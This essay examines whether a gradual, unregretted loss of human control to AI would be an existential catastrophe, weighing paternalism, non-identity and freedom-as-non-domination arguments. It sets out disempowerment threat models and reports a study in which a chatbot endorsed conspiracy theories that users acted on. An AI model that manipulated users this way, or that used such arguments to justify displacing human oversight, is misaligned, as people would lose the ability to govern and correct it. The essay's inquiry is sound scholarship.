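# Is losing control to AI a catastrophe if nobody regrets it? The paternalism and status quo bias objections

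## What is a loss of human control that nobody regrets, and why do some call it a catastrophe?

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which humanity loses influence over its own future step by step, as artificial intelligence takes over work and decisions that economies, governments and cultures now rely on people for. No machine seizes power, and there may be no single day when anyone could say control had passed. The best-known statement of the idea is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues. They argue that the process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential for a good future, whether or not anyone dies.

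The dispute is about a scenario in which people lose control to AI but remain safe and rich and do not want their influence back. Few people need an argument that versions ending in poverty or extinction would be bad. A loss is unregretted if the people who live after it do not wish it undone, for whatever reason, including never having thought about it. Endorsement is a stronger condition, because it requires people to approve of the change after considering it and the alternatives.

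### How people could lose influence without a takeover

An AI system is usually called aligned if it does what its makers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies, and call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it brings about what people want. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists what keeps today's institutions roughly aligned: people vote, decide what to buy, and supply the labour and thinking that institutions cannot run without. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, only votes and purchases will be left to keep institutions aligned.

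Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, bases his argument mainly on governments' need for their citizens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, which a government with automated farms and an automated army would not have to do.

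In the economy, competition drives the change. A financial firm that hands its trading to AI beats rivals that do not, so the rivals follow. Later, a board that overrules its AI advisers may see the share price fall, and putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation may seem reckless. Throughout, each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asks. In Duvenaud's account, politics shifts once most citizens live on a state income and can improve their lot only by campaigning for a larger one. He thinks governments that leave such citizens real power will be unstable and lose ground to governments that do not.

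Culture is the vaguest part of the story. Communities with ruinous customs used to die out or copy their neighbours. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. Wealth has weakened that check, and AI systems that produce culture and pass it to one another could spread beliefs and customs that don't benefit people.

Whether events would take this course is debatable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. Such criticisms bear on how likely the outcome is, but not on how to judge it morally if it happened.

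### Losing influence and losing welfare

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay at least as well off as before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose influence and can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Economic growth makes the relative kind possible. If an economy became a thousand times larger while the human share of it fell from 100% to 1%, people would still have ten times as much as they started with.

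Writers on AI risk have not always distinguished benign losses of control from harmful ones. In an online forum comment in April 2024, Matthew Barnett raised this objection to Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Barnett contrasted a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income but live well and are "generally treated well" with one in which AI systems keep them poor and oppressed. He considered the first acceptable and more or less the default result of AI, and the second much worse and less likely. He complained that using one word for both allows a writer to argue for the mild outcome and then present it as alarming as the terrible one. Dung conceded that disempowerment needed a clearer explanation and said that the term fitted the second world better, though he thought that either conclusion would matter a good deal.

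Barnett's complaint is fair, so anyone who calls relative disempowerment a catastrophe has to make the case without appealing to hunger, oppression or extinction.

A finer division of the concept helps to locate what remains. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, considers AI systems that actively seize power, which is a different route, but his account of where humans might end up applies to the gradual route as well. He distinguishes three conditions:

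- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, in that they can get people to do what they otherwise would not.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning in what they do.
- Disenfranchisement: humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

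Absolute disempowerment includes incapacitation, but relative disempowerment can consist of disenfranchisement alone, with every ordinary good of private life intact. It is harder to settle whether relative disempowerment also involves domination. On one view, which Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, a party dominates others if it could control them, even if it never does. Powerful AI systems would plausibly have that ability from the start. But control can also be legitimate, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach doesn't seem to disempower the team. A defender of benevolent AI rule can say the same of rulers whose population is happy with them, if that happiness amounts to consent. Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment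 is undesirable, and remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons for alarm, that institutions will stop giving people what they want and that humanity will irrecoverably lose its potential. Both apply if people are starving and powerless. If people are comfortable and do not mind having lost control, they have what they want, so the first reason does not apply.

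Defining a society as aligned when it satisfies people's wants makes this worse, because a society can then become aligned by changing either what people get or what they want. Suppose that citizens want a say in government and do not have one. The government could give them a say, or two generations of schooling and entertainment could produce citizens who never think about it. By this definition, both societies are equally well aligned. Anyone who thinks that something has gone wrong in the second needs a standard other than satisfied wants to explain why, and in this literature that standard is potential.

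### What it means to lose potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His later and more familiar definition, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He also counts near-complete destruction, where some minor kinds of flourishing survive or a remote chance of recovery remains.

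These definitions do not require suffering, or even an event that people at the time would recognise as a disaster. Ord says that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would qualify if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may have fixed a catastrophic outcome for the rest of its life. The comparison fits a loss of control that nobody regrets well, because a child who never went to school may grow up with little idea of what it missed.

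Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". He calls the last an unrecoverable dystopia, and divides dystopias by how many of the people in them want to be there. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains the division with examples. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, which persists only because no individual can change it alone. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks either rule. All its citizens hate it, but it goes on for ever. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as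 in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want things as they are.

The desired kind is the closest to an unregretted loss of control, but the match is loose because people can live without regret under an arrangement they never actively wanted. Convergence Analysis reports three of Ord's examples of the desired kind. One is a world that forever fails to recognise some form of injustice, which is bad because of what happens to the victims, whatever the majority feels. Another is a world in which humanity unknowingly replaces itself with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Only the third, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, could contain only people who approve of how they live.

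Bostrom's best-known illustration is a technologically advanced society of complex, intelligent structures, none of which has any experiences. Nobody in it can be content, and on most theories of welfare it contains no welfare at all, so one can condemn it without overruling anyone's view of their own life. A society of real people who are content is harder to condemn. Writers often use Bostrom's example to show how a dystopia could be desired, since the structures might go on insisting that their lives were worth living.

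By these definitions, a world full of contented people can be a dystopia if it falls far enough short of what was possible. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a world in which everyone, forever, enjoys the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of happiness, might have to call that a dystopia because vastly more happiness was attainable. The entry notes that other moral theories imply different verdicts.

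Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the dependence on values easier to see. She finds the word "potential" unclear, and argues that its most defensible reading turns it into a claim about expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Write E₀ for the expected value of the future before an event, E₁ for its expected value afterwards, and Eₓ for its expected value if humanity instead went extinct at once and without pain. The event is then an existential catastrophe, roughly, when

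E₀ − E₁ > α(E₀ − Eₓ),

where α is a large fraction below 1. For illustration, set Eₓ at 0, E₀ at 100 and α at 0.8. A comfortable handover of control to AI counts as a catastrophe if the future after it is worth less than 20. Someone who thinks that contented human lives are most of what a good future can offer might put that future at 90 and see no catastrophe. Someone who thinks that a self-governing humanity would have gone on to build something incomparably better might put it at 5. People's regret does not appear in the formula. Their contentment can affect E₁, but how much it adds depends on a theory of what makes a future good, and that theory is what the two sides disagree about.

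The formula also does not imply that losing human control is a catastrophe. Greaves says that replacing *Homo sapiens* with another kind of being, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the new beings share the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Ord likewise did not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or of humanity's successors, as a passage in *Are existential risks just about humanity* confirms. Calling the loss of control a catastrophe therefore requires a further premise that connects it to the loss of potential.

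Duvenaud argues that the beings that win an unregulated competition will be those that grow fastest, and that growth for its own sake is unlikely to produce much that anyone values. He thinks people who still hold power can avoid that, and can still hand the future to worthier successors if they decide they should. He grants that a future without human control might turn out well by luck, but sees no reason to rely on luck. 80,000 Hours also accepts that some kinds of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. It worries about an unintentional handover that "few of us would endorse". Here "us" means people alive today, which is what the critics object to.

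The other possible premise is that governing is itself part of humanity's potential, so losing the ability to govern is a loss however well the machines manage things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a suitable description of what would be lost. It treats control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset goals, which many sensible local delegations can erode over time. On this account, delegating a task is harmless as long as people can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, however numerous and prosperous they are.

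"Realistic" is the right standard because requiring strict impossibility would be too demanding. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and she still counts its arrival as an existential catastrophe.

### Four reasons why nobody might regret it

People could come to live without regret in several ways, and some of these give more support than others to the idea that losing control was acceptable.

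The simplest reason people might not regret the loss of control is that they never knew anything else. Regret involves a comparison, and people born a century after the handover would have only history books to compare with. Nobody has to deceive them for this to happen, since every generation is in the same position with things that disappeared before it was born.

People who lived through the change could instead get used to it. They would remember having a say and might mind losing it at first, but life would be comfortable and the feeling would fade. Duvenaud expects a long period roughly like this, in which people enjoy something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them.

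Persuasion is different because it works through reasons, which may be good ones. Duvenaud's scenario continues past the comfortable period to a time when land or energy is scarce again. A small group of people occupies an acre and uses its sunlight and power to sustain a few human brains, when the same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings who are more sympathetic and, by some measures, morally superior. The government, or the rest of the economy, comes to see this arrangement as "criminally decadent" and keeping "legacy" humans as an irresponsible use of resources. Duvenaud thinks this is less exotic than it sounds. People already defend property taxes by arguing that they move elderly owners out of houses larger than they need, which makes room for families.

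Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Duvenaud, objected that the Earth holds a negligible share of the resources in space, so humans could surely get a permanent reservation. Duvenaud asked who they would make the agreement with. A unified government can protect a forest for the monkeys that live beside a city, but if the city grows house by house, some neighbour always has a reason to take the next piece of land.

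In Duvenaud's story, the argument is aimed at the humans, but he does not say that they accept it, as they would have to for nobody to regret the loss. It is fairly easy to imagine people who have grown up among minds more impressive than their own concluding, after honest thought, that their claim to the acre was selfish. They may have learned something from a sound argument, or an extremely capable advocate may have made a bad one irresistible, in which case they have lost the land and can no longer see why they should have kept it.

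Finally, people's preferences may have been shaped by whatever benefits from them. 80,000 Hours describes media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, which changes people's preferences and eventually affects politics. No one needs to plan this, because material that makes its audience easier to please will tend to earn more and so spread. Bales mentions a related possibility, that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by changing what humans believe and prefer. He does not classify this as disenfranchisement, since humans would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

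These explanations can combine in one society and even in one person, and a survey of only whether people are content could not distinguish them. Duvenaud's test is more demanding. He expects AI systems to handle most things in a good future, provided that if they asked humans whether they agreed with how things were run, the humans would on reflection say yes. This tests whether people endorse the arrangement, and people who have no regrets might still not endorse it.

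### The contented society

A hypothetical society combines the disputed features. It is prosperous, and some generations after the handover, AI systems make all the large decisions, including how to spend public money, what research to pursue, which laws to pass and how to use the resources of the solar system. People are healthy and free to arrange their private lives as they like, and when asked, 95% say they are content. No vote, strike or revolt would have a realistic chance of taking back control.

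In a population of eight billion, the other 5% would be 400 million people, so it is not literally true that nobody regrets the loss. But those who call this society the result of a catastrophe would do so even if everyone were content. The case does not specify why the majority is content, whether the AI systems have experiences of their own, or how good the future would have been under human direction. It also does not specify whether these particular people would have been born without the handover, which affects whether the handover can have made them worse off.

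Critics raise three objections to calling this society a catastrophe. They say the label is paternalistic, because it overrides competent adults' judgement about their own lives and ascribes a loss to people who say they have suffered none. They also say it imposes present people's values on later people, who will hold different values and have as good a claim to live by them. Finally, they say it reflects status quo bias, a preference for human control because humans have it now rather than for its merits.

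## Can people be worse off for a loss they do not mind?

The people of the contented society could be mistaken when they say they have lost nothing. If a bank closes an account that its owner has forgotten, she is poorer but does not mind, because she does not know. Whether losing a say in the future is like losing the money depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, which philosophers call well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

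### What the theories of well-being imply

In Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, only the duration and intensity of pleasures and pains count, so influence over the future has no value of its own. People in the contented society have lost something only if governing themselves would have given them more pleasure, and with competent machines looking after them it probably would not. John Stuart Mill, also a hedonist, thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both should judge which are better. If taking part in public decisions is a higher pleasure, perhaps no amount of comfort can make up for its absence. But nobody alive today or born after the handover will have experienced both ways of living as an adult member of each society. Many philosophers reject hedonism because they would refuse a lifetime of simulated happiness in Robert Nozick's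 "experience machine".

Under the simplest desire theory, people's well-being depends on what they want now. Those who do not want control back are no worse off without it, while anyone among the discontented 5% who does want it back is worse off because that desire is frustrated. This theory has trouble with people who briefly want something terrible. The encyclopedia's example is a boy who holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub.

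Desire theorists can instead consider a whole life. One way is to add up the desires satisfied over its course, but the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a problem for this with an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and the supply is free and unlimited. Simple addition implies that the addict's life keeps getting better, and that AI systems would raise people's well-being by giving them easy cravings and then satisfying those cravings. Parfit preferred to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. On that version, someone who wants above all to live among people who make their own laws is made worse off by the handover. Most people who grow up in the contented society will have no such desire, so they still lose nothing.

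Another of the encyclopedia's examples shows how someone can have no regrets and still have lost something. An orphan has trained as a monk since early childhood and has led a very sheltered life. He may stay, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either job, so he stays. He has what he wants and regrets nothing, yet his life might have gone better outside. According to an informed desire theory, the best life for him is the one he would want if he knew all the facts, leaving aside facts about value. With that knowledge, he might choose to be a gardener. The theory therefore judges his life by his own informed desires rather than by someone else's view of which life is better.

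People in the contented society may be in the monk's position. They may have read about elections without knowing what it was like for one to matter. If they would want self-government once they understood it, they have lost something by their own standards, even if they tell a survey they are content. But they might not want it, because full information would include the history of human government, with its wars and famines, and a clear view of how well the machines govern.

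Some evidence suggests that people can approve of an influence that works against what they care about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements not truly their own, or actions at odds with their values. The severe forms were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand carrying a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, for example by ending relationships or moving house, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Others had sent personal messages that Claude wrote and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval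 than the baseline.

These are individuals with mistaken beliefs rather than a species without influence. The method could also detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a robust wish to defer. Still, the conspiracy believers resemble the monk, because what harmed them also kept them from noticing the harm.

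The informed desire theory has a weakness that matters for the contented society: what people would want if they were better informed may not benefit them as they are. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes James Griffin's remark that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if he would love it after training his palate. For a similar reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being argues that satisfying a desire is good for a person only if the person actually has that desire. By that standard, giving a vote to people with no interest in politics would not benefit them. The usual repair is to ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for their actual self. The informed citizen might want the uninformed one to get some political education before getting a vote, or might think it kinder to leave them alone.

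People can most plainly be worse off for a loss they do not mind if self-government is on the objective list of things that make a life go well. Everyone in the contented society then lacks one of those things, including the 95%. Some philosophers would say this is because self-government perfects human nature, as knowledge does. But such lists usually include autonomy instead, meaning directing one's own life in an informed and reflective way. People in the contented society can still do that, at least in private, because they choose their own work, friends and beliefs. They lack a share in collective decisions, but for one voter among hundreds of millions that share was tiny to begin with. Someone who thinks that each person has lost a great deal must therefore find the value in belonging to a people that governs itself, rather than in any individual's influence.

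Critics call objective lists élitist because the lists imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. A hybrid theory avoids this charge by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it, but on that theory the contented majority again loses nothing. An objective list theorist can also accept the charge and reply that an élitist theory may still be true. Even on an objective list, people may be worse off in one respect but better off overall if the machines give them more knowledge, better health and more time for their friends.

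### The contented slave

IEET's *Freedom*, a post about Philip Pettit's work, presents an argument from political philosophy that does not depend on settling what well-being is. If being free meant only that nothing frustrated one's wishes, a prisoner could become free by learning to want whatever the warden wanted, which is absurd. A slave whose kind master never interferes can do as he likes, but the master could stop him tomorrow for any reason or none. Pettit concludes that a person with even a lenient master is not free. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces this view to Roman thinkers, who held that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed.

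The slave's condition is what Pettit calls domination, which requires that the master's power to interfere be arbitrary. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Power that people can effectively contest is compatible with their freedom. In the contented society, no vote, strike or revolt could take back control, so by this definition the machines dominate its people, even if the machines are kind and the people are content.

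*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) draws that conclusion about any superintelligent AI, however friendly, and compares people living under it to the pets of kind owners. Sparrow argues that even a machine certain never to want to harm anyone would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine unable to act against humanity's interests would leave them free. He admits that such cases push intuitions about liberty to their limits.

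The argument shows that a contented person can be unfree, if one accepts Pettit's account of freedom. *Freedom and Actual Interference* reports Ian Carter's rival explanation, that dominated people are less free because domination makes interference more probable. On Carter's account, people would lose very little freedom to a machine that was almost certain to leave them alone. Even on Pettit's account, the argument needs a further premise to show that being unfree makes people worse off, and another to show by how much. *Digital Domination (2025)* argues that AI already subjects its users to domination. If domination is that common, finding it in the contented society does not by itself show that a catastrophe has happened.

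Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, tries to supply the missing premise. He imagines AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides so much better than people do that it becomes irrational for them to insist on their own choices. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over a person's decisions, as happened to Britney Spears for 13 years. Krook says humanity would become a "happy slave", and he holds that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy. Defenders of American slavery, such as George Fitzhugh in 1857, called slaves the happiest people in the world. Krook answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

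Douglass's testimony refutes Fitzhugh, but it does not show that people in the contented society are worse off. Krook concludes from it that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. If that were so, even a hedonist could condemn their situation. The hard case is a society whose people really are happy, and there Krook relies only on the premise that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. He assumes this more than he argues for it, and it is hard to reconcile with how readily people trade some autonomy for pay or security. His scenario also goes further than the contented society, because his machines choose people's partners and dinners as well as their laws.

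The comparison with slavery may also fail because a slave has a master, and after a gradual loss of control people may not have one. Power could be spread across thousands of competing AI systems, none of which could dominate anyone on its own. People would then have no influence over their future but also no master, much as they are subject to the weather. If the systems could coordinate, the charge of domination would apply again.

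Slavery also rests on violence, whereas a handover might consist of lawful decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance (2026)* describes legislatures that see an AI system govern well in one area and delegate another to it, each time with democratic authority, until little is left to delegate. That lawfulness matters more for the people who did the delegating than for their grandchildren, who would be born into the arrangement as many slaves were born into slavery. The benefits would also differ, because a slaveholder lived off the slaves' labour and returned part of it as food and shelter, whereas the machines would produce what people consume.

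Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that friendly AI would dominate people but denies that this would have to be bad. If it were, he says, people should also hope that God does not exist, since nobody could overthrow God. He imagines a decadent future humanity about to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI system that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while one that could act against them would stop it. Luck prefers the second, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them when that is right. Parents have this kind of power over children, but only until the children grow up, whereas the people of the contented society would never outgrow the AI's control. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such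 power.

People may be unable to contest the decisions of a much more capable agent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that Pettit developed his theory for rulers and subjects of roughly equal intelligence. People can reform a ministry that dominates them by changing its mandate or replacing its officials, but no reform removes a gap in ability. If so, better institutions could not make people free under benign AI rule, and anyone judging such rule has to decide how much unfreedom matters when everything else goes well.

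### People who would not otherwise have been born

The monk and the slave could each have led another life, but most people in the contented society would never have been born without the handover. This is the non-identity problem. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit starts from the fact that a child conceived a month earlier or later would have been a different child, so small changes can alter who exists. When a British miners' strike closed television down an hour early in 1974, it affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The effects of larger changes eventually reach everyone, and Parfit asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

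He compares two disasters. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people who would have existed anyway, so the technician's choice was worse for them. In the second, a community picks a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a similar leak. By then the policy has changed who met whom and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed under the safe policy. If their lives were worth living on the whole, the policy was not worse for any of them.

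A handover of government and most work to AI would change lives at least as much as railways did. After enough generations, everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it, so nobody would be worse off for it, even if self-government belongs on the objective list. Defenders of the handover also could not say that it made those people better off, unless being brought into existence counts as a benefit. Parfit left that open in the early paper, but in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017) he came to favour principles that recognise such benefits.

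The problem does not extend to decisions made after a person is born. A woman born in the contented society would be the same woman whether or not the AI systems offered to return control when she was thirty. She can therefore be worse off for not getting that offer, although she is not worse off for the original handover. That gives her a possible complaint about how the society is run now, but not about how it came to exist.

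Parfit thought that choices like the risky policy could still be bad. He imagined two medical programmes that would each result in 1,000 children a year being born without a certain disability. One treats women during pregnancy, so the children they are already carrying avoid the disability. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. He was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, and proposed that an outcome is bad if the people in it fare worse than others who could have existed in their place. He admitted that he had yet to explain why this principle should matter and had no adequate reply to people who reject it.

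The principle describes an impersonal loss, one that makes the world worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Greaves's formula is also impersonal, since it compares the expected value of whole futures regardless of whose lives they contain. That makes it suitable for the claim that losing control to AI is a catastrophe. But in Parfit's examples everyone agrees that the people who live have harder lives than those who could have lived instead, while here the two sides disagree about whether life after losing control would be worse.

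The comparison also has to cover futures with different numbers of people, and Parfit restricted his principle to cases in which the same number live either way. Suppose the contented future holds 10 billion people with a well-being of 90 each, and a self-governing future would have held 100 billion with a well-being of 20. The totals are 900 billion and 2,000 billion, so the self-governing future is better if the aim is to maximise total well-being, and the contented one is better if the aim is to maximise the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that maximising the total implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

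One could argue that the victims of the catastrophe are the people who live through the change. They exist whether or not it happens, so it can make them worse off in the ordinary sense, and others may have deceived or cheated them out of their influence. They may also want their descendants to govern themselves, but it is doubtful that events long after people die make their lives go worse. Heathwood discusses an example from Parfit, who imagines meeting a sick stranger once, hoping the stranger will recover, and never hearing that the stranger did. It seems implausible that the recovery benefits Parfit. And even a serious wrong to one or two generations does not amount to destroying most of humanity's potential.

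Present people may also owe something to later people, whoever they turn out to be. Some philosophers hold that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off. If so, each generation might be owed a share in governing, much as trustees have duties to heirs not yet born. Parfit remarks that the risky policy does not infringe future people's autonomy, since nobody can consult them now. That is less convincing for a permanent transfer of control, which removes choices they could have made once alive. Defenders of a duty to share control with later people still have to explain why those people are owed something they do not want.

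Subjectivists, who hold that how well a life goes depends on the attitudes of the person living it, can press that last point. Heathwood quotes Peter Railton's principle that whatever is good for people must connect with what they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. It is hard to see how something could benefit people who will never take any interest in it. If the people of the contented society studied the alternative carefully and still did not care about self-government, calling their situation a catastrophe for them would rely on a value that none of them shares. To count as one on the illustrative figures for Greaves's formula, losing self-government would have to remove more than four fifths of the future's value while billions of people went on living contentedly. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy belongs on the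 list at all, so it is a doubtful basis for such a serious judgment.

The reply does not cover people who lived through the change and minded it, or people who would mind if they knew more. It also does not answer someone who agrees with subjectivists about well-being but thinks a self-governing humanity would have created far more well-being in other people's lives. That person values self-government as a means, so their case for calling its loss a catastrophe depends on a forecast of what humans would have done with it.

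## Is it paternalistic to call it a loss on their behalf?

The critics first object that it is paternalistic to call the contented society a catastrophe. Philosophers usually reserve "paternalism" for something narrower than the belief that people misjudge their own lives, and the charge fits some responses to a loss of control much better than others.

### What paternalism is

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that one party treats another paternalistically when three conditions hold:

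- Interference: the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- No consent: the other person has not consented to it.
- Motive: the first party does it only because they believe it will make the other person better off, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety meets all three conditions if the riders would rather not wear them.

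Dworkin separates soft paternalism from hard with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Dworkin also separates weak paternalism, which may overrule only the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which may also overrule their aims. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seat belt, because going without one defeats her own purpose. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he sincerely cares more about feeling the wind in his hair than about safety.

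The claim that people in the contented society would want self-government if they understood it is paternalistic in the soft, weak sense, because it appeals to what they would choose. If they would still decline self-government with full understanding, only a strong paternalist could insist on giving it to them for their own good. Begon's review *Recent Work on: Paternalism* finds that even philosophers hostile to paternalism consider it only presumptively wrong, so a good enough reason can justify it. A critic who showed that preventing the handover was paternalistic would therefore still have to show that the reasons for preventing it were too weak.

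### Does the charge fit?

Calling the contented society the result of a catastrophe does not interfere with the choices of anyone living in it. Begon reports David Enoch's argument that it is not wrong to believe someone will choose badly if the evidence supports it, only to act on that belief. Jonathan Quong defines paternalism by its insulting low opinion of someone's ability to run their own life, but his definition also covers only acts motivated by that opinion.

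People who warn of an existential catastrophe usually want somebody to prevent it, however, so critics can object that the actions they recommend are paternalistic. The objection would be clearest if AIs already ruled and a minority overthrew them against the wishes of the other 95%, on the grounds that self-government was good for the majority. This would be hard, strong paternalism.

Preventing the handover is different, because the later people do not yet exist and have no will to override, but it could still be paternalistic. Dworkin requires only that the person has not consented, which can be true of someone who doesn't know what is happening. Daniel Groll, another philosopher Begon discusses, imagines a doctor who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed.

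The doctor takes away a decision that the patient would soon have been able to make. Preventing a handover need not take any decision away from later people, who could still choose to hand control to AI. The handover is more like the surgery, since it settles the matter before they can have an opinion. A ban on AI government that nobody could ever repeal would also settle it, and would be open to the same complaint.

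Critics could argue more strongly from what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, which also restricts people other than those it protects. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers mainly to protect smokers from a risk they have accepted. Likewise, a law against giving AI systems political power would restrict today's companies and governments to protect later people who would have been happy with the result. But smokers accept the risk before they take it, while people in the contented society approve of the handover only after it has shaped their lives. Those particular people are also never born if the law works.

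Two columns about having children discuss whether one can be paternalistic towards people who may never exist. In one of them, *Is Anti-Natalism Objectionably Paternalistic?*, Siscoe (2023) suggests that people who believe there is a duty not to have children, because life is bad, are deciding what is best for future people against what those people would strongly want. She admits that nobody has access to future people's preferences, and infers them from the fact that most living people, including many who suffer greatly, are glad to exist. This inference is less useful here, because the dispute is about people whose preferences have come to differ from those of people alive now.

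Rossi (2023), in *If Anti-Natalism Is Objectionably Paternalistic, Then So Is Family Planning*, replies that Siscoe's reasoning would condemn a Catholic couple who use the rhythm method to delay having children until they can give them a stable home. In his view, paternalism is objectionable only if it interferes with a choice the person is entitled to make. A parent who stops a small child from playing hopscotch at the edge of a roof does nothing wrong, however much the child wants to play. So Siscoe would have to show that possible people have a right to exist in order to condemn the refusal to have children as paternalistic.

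Someone who wants to prevent the handover can give the same reply. Critics would need to show that the contented people have a right to be born, or that whoever is born instead has a right to find AI already in charge. Neither seems likely. Whoever is born may well have a right to choose AI government, but preventing the handover now does not violate that right.

Someone who calls it a loss may also lack the motive that paternalism requires, which is concern for the other person's own good. Greaves's formula is about the value of the whole future, which someone can want to protect without thinking about the good of the people in the contented society. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, makes a similar point about a teenager who sees no worth in his life after a setback and decides to end it. One could stop him because his life has impersonal value, whether or not it is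 good for him. Bou-Habib (2011), in *Distributive Justice, Dignity, and the Lifetime View*, takes a similar position, but the impersonal value he has in mind is that of autonomy. Davies reports Bou-Habib's suggestion that such an intervention may not be paternalistic, because it isn't done for the person's own good.

This answers the charge as stated, but it may not satisfy critics. Dworkin distinguishes paternalism from legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is wrong or degrading. His example is a ban on "dwarf tossing", a barroom contest in which the people thrown are paid and wear protection, for reasons other than preventing injury or corruption. Denying people the society they prefer for the sake of a value that benefits none of them looks rather like moralism. Liberals who object to paternalism usually object to moralism too, and people may find it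 no better to be overruled for an impersonal value than for their own good.

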